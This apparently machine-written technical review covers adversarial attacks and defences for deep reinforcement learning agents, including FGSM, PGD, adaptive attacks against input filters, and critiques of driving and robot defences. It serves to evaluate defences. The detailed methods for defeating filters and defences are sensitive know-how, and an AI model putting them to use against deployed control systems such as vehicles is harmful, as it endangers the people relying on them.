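# Testing deep reinforcement learning defences against many attacks and dynamic adversaries

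## Agents, attacks and three kinds of test

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a game character or a car. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The early successes were on Atari video games. Later agents beat people at board games, and researchers now apply the method to driving, power networks and the defence of computer systems, as Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) describe in *SoK*.

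These agents have the same weakness as neural networks in general. A carefully chosen change to the input can completely alter the output, even if a person would not notice the change. By 2017 researchers had shown that this works on game-playing agents, and they have since attacked agents through their actions, opponents and surroundings. They have also proposed many defences. These are hard to test because a defence's score depends on the attacks used, and an agent that withstands the attack its designers had in mind may fail badly against another.

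### The agent and its return

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), uses the example of a car that has to decide when to change lanes. The car is the agent. At each time step, its sensors produce an observation, such as a camera image and the speeds of nearby vehicles. The observation is only a partial view of the state, which is the true position and speed of everything on the road. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that turns the observation into a probability for each action (stay in lane, move left or move right). The car acts, the traffic moves, the car receives a reward and a new observation, and the loop repeats. The environment's dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action.

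Suppose the designers give the car one point for every second of progress and take away 50 for a collision, which also ends the episode. A clean one-minute drive is then worth 60 points. A drive that ends in a crash after ten seconds is worth 10 − 50 = −40. This total is the return, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

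Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (the motorway figures use $\gamma = 1$, so every second counts the same). The expectation averages over the traffic and the policy's random choices. The network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so an attacker can study a policy that doesn't change.

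### Where an attacker can act

The trained agent under attack is the victim, whether or not it has a defence. An attacker can reach it in several places:

- Observations. The attacker alters what the sensors report and leaves the road alone. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest malicious software in the image-processing chain, or interference with a wireless link between a robot and its computer.
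- Actions. The policy orders one steering angle and the car carries out a slightly different one, because the attacker has got into the actuator or the signal that controls it.
- Reward or training data. This attack does its work before deployment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that only delayed or dropped rewards at random, and still left agents learning Atari games close to random play.
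- Environment dynamics. The attacker changes how the world responds, for instance by altering the road surface or the way weight is distributed in a robot's body.
- Opponents. Another driver, or another player, takes ordinary legal actions that happen to lead the victim into states it handles badly. This attacker needs no access to the victim's sensors, and attackers of this sort have beaten a superhuman Go program.

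Wu and colleagues' survey adds the model itself, since someone with access to the weights can simply change them.

A threat model specifies which of these things the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the victim. For observations, the limit is usually a perturbation size, epsilon ($\varepsilon$), which is the largest change the attacker may make to each observed value. A white-box attacker has the policy's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to query the policy by feeding it observations and recording its outputs. Xiao and colleagues point out that estimating a gradient by nudging each of $n$ input values up and down takes $2n$ queries, so an image with 10,000 values needs 20,000 queries.

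*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defender should rely on very little secrecy. It applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the attacker knows how the defence works and only something like a key, which is easy to replace and impossible to extract, may stay secret.

### Two gradient attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for altering an input, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They devised it for image classifiers. For an agent it becomes

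$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the true observation, $x'$ the altered one, and $L$ a loss that is high when the policy gives little probability to the action it would otherwise have preferred. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input value, the direction in which $L$ rises. FGSM throws away the size of the slope, keeps the sign, and moves every value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction.

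Such small steps matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shift is 10, although each input moves by only 0.01. The shift is this large because of the direction in which the inputs move. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one kind of network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Training on FGSM images cut the error to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the noise.

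Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k})\big)\Big)$$

Each round of PGD computes the gradient at the current point and takes a step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original observation. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and Schott and colleagues report that PGD needs tens to hundreds.

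### One bad action changes every later state

A driving agent's mistake affects what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture. Suppose that in the ninth second an attacker alters one observation so that the car in the next lane disappears from it. The agent moves left, the cars collide, and the episode ends with a score of −40 instead of 60. Altering one step out of sixty has lowered the score by 100 points. Even without a collision, the agent would now be in a different lane among different cars, perhaps in a situation that was rare in training.

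Schott and colleagues note that an altered observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's action. A change in the dynamics at one step alters the next state directly, so its effect carries through to the end of the episode.

FGSM and PGD in the form above look for an observation that makes the policy choose a different action now. That action may be harmless, as when the car moves right instead of staying put and nothing happens. The attacker's goal is a low return, and Wu and colleagues observe that attacks which push for a poor action at each step may not reduce the cumulative reward very effectively. Xiao and colleagues instead train a second network to produce perturbations that minimise the victim's expected return. With the victim's policy fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with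 the sign reversed. Training the attacker can take a lot of compute, but running it afterwards takes little, and it can plan ahead, for example by waiting fifty steps before perturbing an observation. An agent that has withstood only step-by-step gradient attacks has therefore not been tested against an attacker that directly optimises for low return.

### The main defences

Adversarial training puts attacked episodes into the victim's training so that it learns to withstand them. Behind it stands a max–min problem,

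$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;J(\pi,\delta)$$

in which $\Delta$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows and $J(\pi,\delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\delta$. Nobody can usually solve the inner minimum exactly, so training relies on whatever attack the designers choose to run. If that attack stays fixed, training is fast but the protection is limited, in Schott and colleagues' assessment.

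A learned opponent has its own policy, which improves alongside the victim's during training. The opponent gains what the victim loses. Training this way puts more pressure on the victim but is less stable. Some researchers keep a pool of opponents, including past versions, so that the victim does not specialise against one of them.

Regularised training penalises a policy whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. Certified training also computes a limit on how far the output can move for any input perturbation up to $\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers only those perturbations, so it does not extend to the actions of a rival driver.

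Other defences leave the policy's training mostly unchanged. Detection methods look for abnormal observations or patterns of action, but have trouble with stealthy or infrequent attacks. Input cleaning tries to remove the perturbation before the observation reaches the policy, for instance with a denoising network. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the output probabilities of the first, which smooths the decision boundaries, but effective gradient attacks and black-box attacks still succeed against it. Schott and colleagues warn that stacking layers of defence does not necessarily make an agent more robust.

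### Static tests, adaptive attacks and dynamic adversaries

A static test runs the victim against attacks that the testers chose in advance and do not adapt to the defence. The testers might run FGSM and PGD from a software library with default settings and report the victim's return under each attack.

An adaptive attack is designed or trained against a particular defence. The need for such attacks is clearest with gradient masking, where a defence leaves the network with gradients that are useless to an attacker, perhaps because they are tiny or noisy. FGSM and PGD then fail and the agent looks robust, but the harmful observations still exist and another search method could find them. Carlini and colleagues therefore call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and ask the designers of a defence to work out what could defeat it and then try that. For a reinforcement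 learning victim, one direct way is to train a new attacker, which the victim never faced in training, against the finished defence.

Researchers can test a defence with adaptive attacks and still miss attacks that would beat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated. They did not test reinforcement learning agents, but sequential decisions don't make a defence any easier to evaluate.

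A dynamic adversary changes its behaviour during deployment, either on a schedule or in response to the defence. It might attack for a hundred steps and then stop, or switch from false observations to interfering with the steering once the first method stops working. Being dynamic is separate from being adaptive. An attacker who builds a perturbation for one specific defence and then applies it identically at every step is adaptive but not dynamic. If an attacker instead alternates between two library attacks every hundred steps, the attack is dynamic but not fitted to the victim, and the test is still static if the schedule was set beforehand.

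### A new adversary or a new environment

The road surface may change because it has rained or because an attacker has spread oil on it, and the two can look alike to the victim. In Schott and colleagues' formal treatment, an attacker who interferes with the dynamics becomes part of the dynamics from the victim's point of view. Standen and colleagues describe a related effect when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment seems to keep changing because the other agents keep changing.

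An attacker searches for situations in which a particular policy fails, such as a stretch of road where it brakes too late, while natural changes such as rain occur regardless of the policy. Random variation can therefore miss failures that a search would find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of turning up a failure. If an agent trained on dry roads crashes on wet ones, the crash reveals a real gap between training and deployment, but it doesn't measure how the agent copes with a hostile driver on a dry road. When an experiment changes both the attacker and the surroundings, its results can't show which caused a drop in return, so a clean test varies one and holds the other fixed.

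### Why a static test gives only an upper bound

Let $\Delta$ again be every attack that the threat model allows, and let $A$ be the finite list of attacks in a test, all of them drawn from $\Delta$. The lowest return over a short list cannot be lower than the lowest return over a longer list that contains it:

$$\min_{\delta\in A}J(\pi,\delta)\;\ge\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}J(\pi,\delta)$$

The test measures the left side, but a defender wants to know the right side. If the car's lowest return over ten attacks is 52, its return under the worst allowed attack is at most 52 and may be −40.

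Suppose the designers promise an expected return of at least 45 under every attack allowed by $\Delta$. A single attack from $\Delta$ that lowers the expected return to 30 refutes the promise, however many other attacks fail. If ten attacks all leave the expected return above 45, testers learn only that those ten are not counterexamples. Testers estimate expected returns from a limited number of episodes, so a run of bad luck can make an attack look stronger than it is, and a refutation needs enough episodes to rule that out. An attack from outside $\Delta$ cannot refute the promise, but it may show that the designers should have promised more.

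Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument for classifiers, in terms of loss, and say that it extends naturally to reinforcement learning. They call the gap between the true worst case and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to the attack. To measure how large this gap can get, they replaced the exact gradient with a search that makes small random changes to the whole image, in opposite directions, and compares the results, so masked gradients do not stop it. Under this search, an image-denoising defence fell from 75 per cent accuracy in its original evaluation to 0, and a defence that relied on randomness fell from 36 per cent to under 1. Of the five defences in their summary, only adversarial training, at 47 per cent in the original evaluation, stayed above 10 per cent.

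The inequality also holds for adaptive attacks, because they are members of $\Delta$ and a failed search proves nothing about the attacks it did not reach. They push the upper bound down towards the true value, and how far depends partly on how much computation the attacker uses. One experiment offers some hope of telling when the bound has stopped moving. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. This is good evidence about small perturbations of two sets of images, but much weaker evidence about an opponent with a whole game in which to look for a mistake. Only a proof gives a lower bound, and existing certificates cover narrow threat models.

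### What a 2025 survey found

Wu and colleagues set out to review attacks and defences published between 2021 and 2025, and their main criticism is that most defences suit only particular kinds of attack. Their summary table lists the attacks each defence is effective against. An early example of adversarial training, on the game Pong, is listed as effective against FGSM and random noise, the same two methods used in its training. A few defences have broader entries, including two forms of distillation listed against "generic adversarial attacks", but Wu and colleagues also report that highly adaptive attacks can get round distillation.

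Standen and colleagues probably overstated the point two years earlier when they wrote that adversarial training in deep reinforcement learning gives robustness only to the specific attack in use. Some protection carries over to other attacks in the same family, meaning attacks that share a threat model and a way of finding the perturbation. The Pong agents, for example, also resisted perturbations of other strengths. Less protection carries over between families. Schott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erdem and Üre in which agents trained against attacks on observations alone, or on actions alone, remained vulnerable to an attacker who divided its effort between the two.

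Wu and colleagues also warn in their survey that defences that rely on static training may stop working in the long run when attacks evolve. They offer this as a possibility, with a citation but no measurements of their own, so it is better read as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

Finally, Schott and colleagues argue that the field has no common standard of evaluation. Most studies use their own task and their own attack, and few report safety violations, computing requirements or whether the defence runs fast enough for real use. Two benchmark suites, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite and Robust-Gymnasium, have begun to provide a standard, though Schott and colleagues describe them as promising but immature. A shared set of disturbances lets researchers compare defences on equal terms, but it is a static test unless they train a new attacker against each defence.

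## A driving agent defended against one attack

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, built a defence for a simulated driving agent and tested it against one attack, FGSM. The defence recovered much of the reward lost to the attack. But the attack did not take the defence into account, so the test does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

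### Three filters and an average

The agent drives in Highway-env, a collection of simple traffic simulations. At each step it receives 25 numbers describing the positions and speeds of vehicles, and picks one of five actions (move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on). Its policy is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return that would follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Mohan and colleagues trained the network for 6,000 episodes in unattacked traffic and did not retrain it.

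Their defence cleans each observation before it reaches the policy. Three filters work side by side:

- Random noise. This filter adds a small random amount to each value, which may break up the attacker's pattern.
- An autoencoder. This is a small neural network trained on 5,000 clean observations to reproduce its own input. The hope is that it will turn an attacked observation back into something like a clean one. Its narrowest layer has 64 units, more than the 25 inputs, so nothing in its shape forces it to discard anything.
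- Principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the directions in which clean observations vary most. The filter keeps the part of an observation that lies along those directions and drops the rest.

The policy then acts on the plain average of the three filtered observations. Mohan and colleagues ran 100 episodes per scenario, first on a highway and then at a merge.

| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merge reward | Merge collision rate |
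|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise only | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder only | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA only | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The averaged defence tripled the attacked agent's reward on the highway and brought it almost back to normal at the merge. Over 100 episodes, those gains are far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear why the average does so much better than any single filter. Mohan and colleagues hypothesise that when one filter fails on an input, the others compensate.

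The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon$, so readers can't tell how large the attack was. It also reports no run with the defence on and the attack off. The filters distort clean observations too, so the defence itself may have caused some of the gap between 18.38 and 30.63, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the continuing attack.

They also expect the combination to be especially useful where the kind of perturbation varies or is unknown. Their experiments can't support that, because the setup "focuses solely on FGSM state perturbations". They leave PGD and black-box attacks to future work. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which also defends agents by cleaning their inputs, had already described an FGSM attacker as weak.

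### The gradient stops at the policy

The attacker computes the gradient on the bare policy, which is a more serious problem than the choice of FGSM. At every step, the published algorithm runs FGSM on that policy, then passes the result through the filters, averages their outputs and lets the policy act.

Write $D$ for the whole defence, so that the agent actually driving is $\pi(D(s))$. The attacker in the test uses

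$$\tilde s = s+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(\pi(s))\big)$$

whereas an attacker who knows about the defence would use

$$\tilde s = s+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(\pi(D(s)))\big).$$

The test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy and none of the filters in front of it.

An invented example with two inputs shows how much this can matter. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, and the agent must choose between staying in its lane and moving left. The readings, relative to a typical distance, are $s=(0.3,\,0.3)$. The action gap is the agent's score for staying minus its score for moving, which equals $w\cdot s$ with $w=(3,-1)$. The agent moves if the gap is negative. Here the gap is $0.9-0.3=0.6$, so the agent stays.

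The attacker may change each reading by at most $\varepsilon=0.4$. FGSM on the bare policy lowers the first reading by 0.4, because its weight is positive, and raises the second by 0.4, because its weight is negative. The readings become $(-0.1,\,0.7)$. Without a defence, the gap falls to $-0.3-0.7=-1.0$ and the agent changes lane.

We now add a PCA filter. The two sensors always agree in clean data, so the filter keeps only the direction $(1,1)$, which means it replaces both readings with their average. The average of $-0.1$ and $0.7$ is $0.3$, so the filter restores the original observation exactly. The gap is 0.6 again, and the defence looks perfect.

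An attacker who takes the gradient through the filter gets a different answer. With the filter in place, the gap is

$$w\cdot D(s)=3\cdot\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}-\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}=s_1+s_2,$$

so both readings now have a weight of $+1$ and the attacker lowers both. The move is $(-0.4,-0.4)$, to $(-0.1,-0.1)$. The sensors agree with each other, so the filter has nothing to remove. The gap is $-0.2$ and the agent changes lane.

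The filter helps a little, raising the $\varepsilon$ an attacker needs to make the gap negative from just above 0.15 to just above 0.3. But testing with only the first attack would suggest that no $\varepsilon$ is large enough, because that attack always moves the two readings by equal amounts in opposite directions and the filter cancels the change.

Averaging several filters still stops the first attack but not the second. Suppose one filter passes the observation through unchanged, as the noise filter does on average, and the other two project it onto $(1,1)$. Under the first attack, the gap is the average of $-1.0$, $0.6$ and $0.6$, or about 0.07, and the agent stays in its lane. Under the second attack, all three filters give $-0.2$, so the average is also $-0.2$.

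An attacker could compute the gradient through the real ensemble without any special technique. The PCA step is linear, the autoencoder is an ordinary neural network, and the noise filter passes changes in its input through unaltered except where it clips a value. The attacker can average the gradient over several random draws to account for the noise.

When a filter has no usable gradient, attackers often run it as normal but compute the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of image-cleaning defences, reports that BPDA works fairly well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly, but much less well against cleaning by diffusion models, which noticeably change even a clean image. BPDA would also fail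 against the two-sensor filter, because treating the projection as if it did nothing gives back the weights $(3,-1)$, which produce the attack that the filter cancels.

None of this proves that the driving ensemble would fail. Its filters are more complicated than a projection onto one line, and Mohan and colleagues did not run the attack that would show whether it fails. The reward of 18.38 is an upper bound on what the agent would earn under the worst attack of that size, and the paper gives no evidence of how much less it would earn.

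### More attacks in the same position

A follow-up paper, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), released a software library that tests agents against three attacks: FGSM, PGD and one that alters only the few most influential inputs. The defences it tests do not include the 2025 ensemble. As before, the attack code receives the observation and the policy, and the defence then processes the attack's output. A wider choice of attacks doesn't help with the two-sensor problem if none of them takes the filter into account.

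In the library's highway runs, an undefended DQN kept about 97 per cent of its clean return under FGSM, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05. The 2025 agent lost four fifths of its reward to the same method. Without the $\varepsilon$ used against the 2025 agent, we cannot tell whether that agent was more fragile or the attack on it was larger.

Some filters in the benchmark also did more harm than the attacks. One driving agent, trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, kept its full return under all three attacks when it had no defence. With a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones, the agent kept only 15 to 17 per cent.

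PGD lowered the DQN's return less than FGSM did, which is odd because PGD repeats FGSM in smaller steps. By default, it takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. Starting from the true observation, it can change a value by the full $\varepsilon$ only if all ten steps push that value in the same direction, so it may have missed perturbations with higher loss. Alternatively, PGD may have found higher losses, but the resulting actions happened to reduce the return less.

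### What happened to thirteen image defences

Researchers who defend image classifiers ran into these problems earlier. Four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had come with no adaptive test.

One of those four closely resembles the driving defence. It compresses an image by keeping only the strongest components of its frequency spectrum, then gives the reconstructed image to a classifier. Its designers had shown that adversarial images made for the undefended classifier stopped working after compression, the same test Mohan and colleagues ran. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression step as a differentiable function and ran a standard attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for a classifier with no defence.

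Their first lesson is therefore to attack the full defence, including any pre-processing, and it applies to ensembles too. One of the thirteen defences took a majority vote among three classifiers that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. Its designers had measured 13.5 per cent accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the average of the three classifiers' output probabilities and cut accuracy to 1.5 per cent at less than a third of that size. They remark that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak". The parallel with driving is loose, since Mohan and colleagues combine filters in front of a single policy rather than whole classifiers.

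The loss that the attacker maximises also matters. It is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If it is inconsistent, even a perfect search may find an input that doesn't fool the model. One defence had a separate detector for each class of image and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attacker can raise that score by raising every detector's score equally, including that of the correct class, which leaves the decision unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to all the others. Accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent. Consistency is harder to achieve for a driving agent, because the loss would have to track the return of the whole episode.

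An attack also has to fit how the particular defence works. One of the thirteen defences blended each image with randomly chosen others and averaged the classifier's outputs. Its designers tried an adaptive attack that averaged several perturbations, each made without accounting for the blending, and the defence kept about 57 per cent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random blends at every step of the search. This reduced accuracy to 43.9 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the same classifier without the blending.

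Sometimes the standard attack is suitable but stops too early. Another ensemble kept 48 per cent accuracy against PGD with ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, the setting that the driving library later adopted as its default. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26 per cent, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10 per cent. Repeated attempts and a second, quite different search method reduced it to zero.

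Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as templates, since for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Their view that nobody can automate tailoring an attack to a defence is now out of date. By March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, had built a language-model agent that broke 13 per cent of the real defences in their benchmark on its own, and a stronger model broke 21 per cent. Language models have improved a great deal since, so trying a tailored attack probably takes much less effort than it did in 2020.

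### A defence tested by attackers who knew about it

Three years before the driving ensemble, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues published a related defence and attacked it themselves in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022). They tested it on five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, with two trained policies for each. As in the driving study, the defence cleaned the policies' inputs and left the policies unchanged.

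The defence uses two autoencoders, a detector and a denoiser, which both take earlier observations into account. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences and raises an alarm if any value in its reconstruction differs from the observation received by more than a threshold. The denoiser then replaces that observation with its estimate of the true one. Because the denoiser runs only after an alarm, the agents kept at least 91 per cent of their normal reward without an attack. The driving study has no comparable figure.

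Xiong and colleagues first ran four attacks that did not account for the defence. The denoiser had been trained on data from only two of them. The defence raised the reward in all forty combinations of agent and attack. For instance, under an attack that pushes the policy away from its preferred action, one four-legged robot earned a reward of 603 without the defence and 3,516 with it.

They then let the attacker know about the defence. The adapted attacks targeted the denoiser and policy as a single system, and three of them also included a loss term for fooling the detector. On their figures, the defence holds up well. The largest fall in reward was 28 per cent, for the same four-legged robot under the same attack, which would leave it with about 2,530, still four times what it earned undefended.

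The other results give reason for doubt. The reward fell in 16 of the 40 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in 23. For one hopper it rose by 63 per cent, to slightly more than the defended hopper earned with no attack. Xiong and colleagues explain that the attacker must deceive the detector and the policy at once, and that both autoencoders behave partly at random. These difficulties are real for a search, but an attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore that knowledge and run the old attack, so knowing more cannot make the best available attack weaker. Tramèr and colleagues consider it a warning sign when an adaptive attack does little better than an unaware one, and here the adaptive attack often did worse.

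One possible cause is a mismatch between the paper's main text and its appendix. The main text correctly says that the attacker should keep the detector's reconstruction error small to avoid the alarm. The formulas in the appendix instead reward the attacker for pushing the reconstruction away from the true observation, which tends to set off the alarm. If the experiments followed the appendix, three of the four attacks were partly optimised to set off the alarm they needed to avoid, which is an extreme case of an inconsistent loss. Xiong and colleagues also don't describe averaging gradients over the autoencoders' randomness, the step that defeated the image-blending defence.

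The first of these objections does not apply to the fourth attack, which uses a learned attacker. Xiong and colleagues trained it afresh against the complete defended agent, with no separate term for the detector. It lowered the reward of four agents out of ten, by 16 per cent at most, and five agents did better than before. This is the best evidence in the paper that the defence works, though it depends on how thoroughly they trained the attacker. For each agent and attack, the safer figure to quote is the lower of the rewards earned against the informed and uninformed versions of the attack. For the hopper that gained 63 per cent, that is 2,219, rather than the 3,600 or so it earned against the supposedly better-informed attack.

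## Atari and robot-control agents against stronger observation attacks

Unlike the driving ensemble, which faced a single attack, agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots have faced a series of attacks under one threat model, in which the attacker may change each observed value by at most $\varepsilon$ and nothing else. Because the threat model stayed the same, these experiments show how far a measured return can fall when only the search for attacks improves. One defended robot earned a return of 4,292 without an attack and 2,511 under the strongest attack then known, but a new attack in 2021 reduced its return to −1,296.

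The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the agent sets the forces at a robot's joints and earns reward mainly for moving forward. An observation has 11 numbers for the one-legged Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for the four-legged Ant. Researchers rescale these numbers by how much they usually vary, so $\varepsilon=0.15$ lets an attacker change each reading by up to roughly 0.15 of its standard deviation.

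### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this threat model its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, taken from a permitted set:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s : |\hat s_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

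The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$. If a barrier is 30 metres ahead and the attacker reports 31, the car brakes as if the barrier were 31 metres away, even though it has only 30 metres in which to stop.

For a fixed policy, the value $\tilde V$ under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

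where $p$ gives the probability of each next state. In words: try every permitted observation, see which actions it would cause, and keep the one with the lowest total of reward now and attacked value later. Repeating this update converges to the exact worst case, provided there are few enough states to list.

The defender's problem is harder, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and staying earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that always picks the rewarded action has a value of 100 from any state. An attacker who can show any state in place of any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and picks either action with equal probability has a value of 50 from every state, attacked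 or not. A policy that always stays has a value of 0 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, so the random policy beats it only from state 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy is best from every state under this attack.

They assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state, which rules out attackers who switch tactics partway through an episode. If the victim's policy is memoryless and the attack limit applies to each step separately, this assumption doesn't weaken the strongest possible attack, because the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal solution that depends only on the state. The argument fails for a victim with memory, such as one with a detector that tracks recent observations.

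### Penalising changes of action

If no permitted observation changes the agent's actions much, no attacker can do much harm. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss of value:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is 0 when two sets of action probabilities agree and 1 when they do not overlap. The constant is $\alpha=2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|R|$, which makes the bound very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but an attacker can remove at most 100 points of value. The bound therefore adds information only when the distance is below about 0.005. It is mainly useful for justifying a penalty during training.

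For robots, the penalty goes into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. The policy outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and adds random variation with covariance $\Sigma$. The defended version, SA-PPO, adds this penalty:

$$\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

For each state visited in training, the algorithm searches for the permitted observation that moves the average action furthest and penalises that distance. A plain gradient search starting at $\hat s=s$ can't move, because the distance is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics avoids this by adding random noise to the search, but it may still miss the worst observation. Convex relaxation instead replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler bounds that contain it, which gives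 a single upper bound on the distance for every observation in $B(s)$.

The Atari agents are DQNs, which pick the action with the highest estimated return $Q(s,a)$. Let $a^*$ be its choice on the true state. SA-DQN adds

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

which is positive when some permitted observation lets another action overtake $a^*$, and stops falling once $a^*$ leads by a small margin $c$.

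RADIAL, the method that Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed, also weighs how much a changed action would matter. It computes a lower bound $\underline Q$ and an upper bound $\overline Q$ on each action's estimate over all permitted observations. For the action $a$ that the agent took and each alternative $y$, the added loss is

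$$Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\big)$$

where $Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ is the amount by which $a$ beats $y$ on the true state, or zero if it doesn't.

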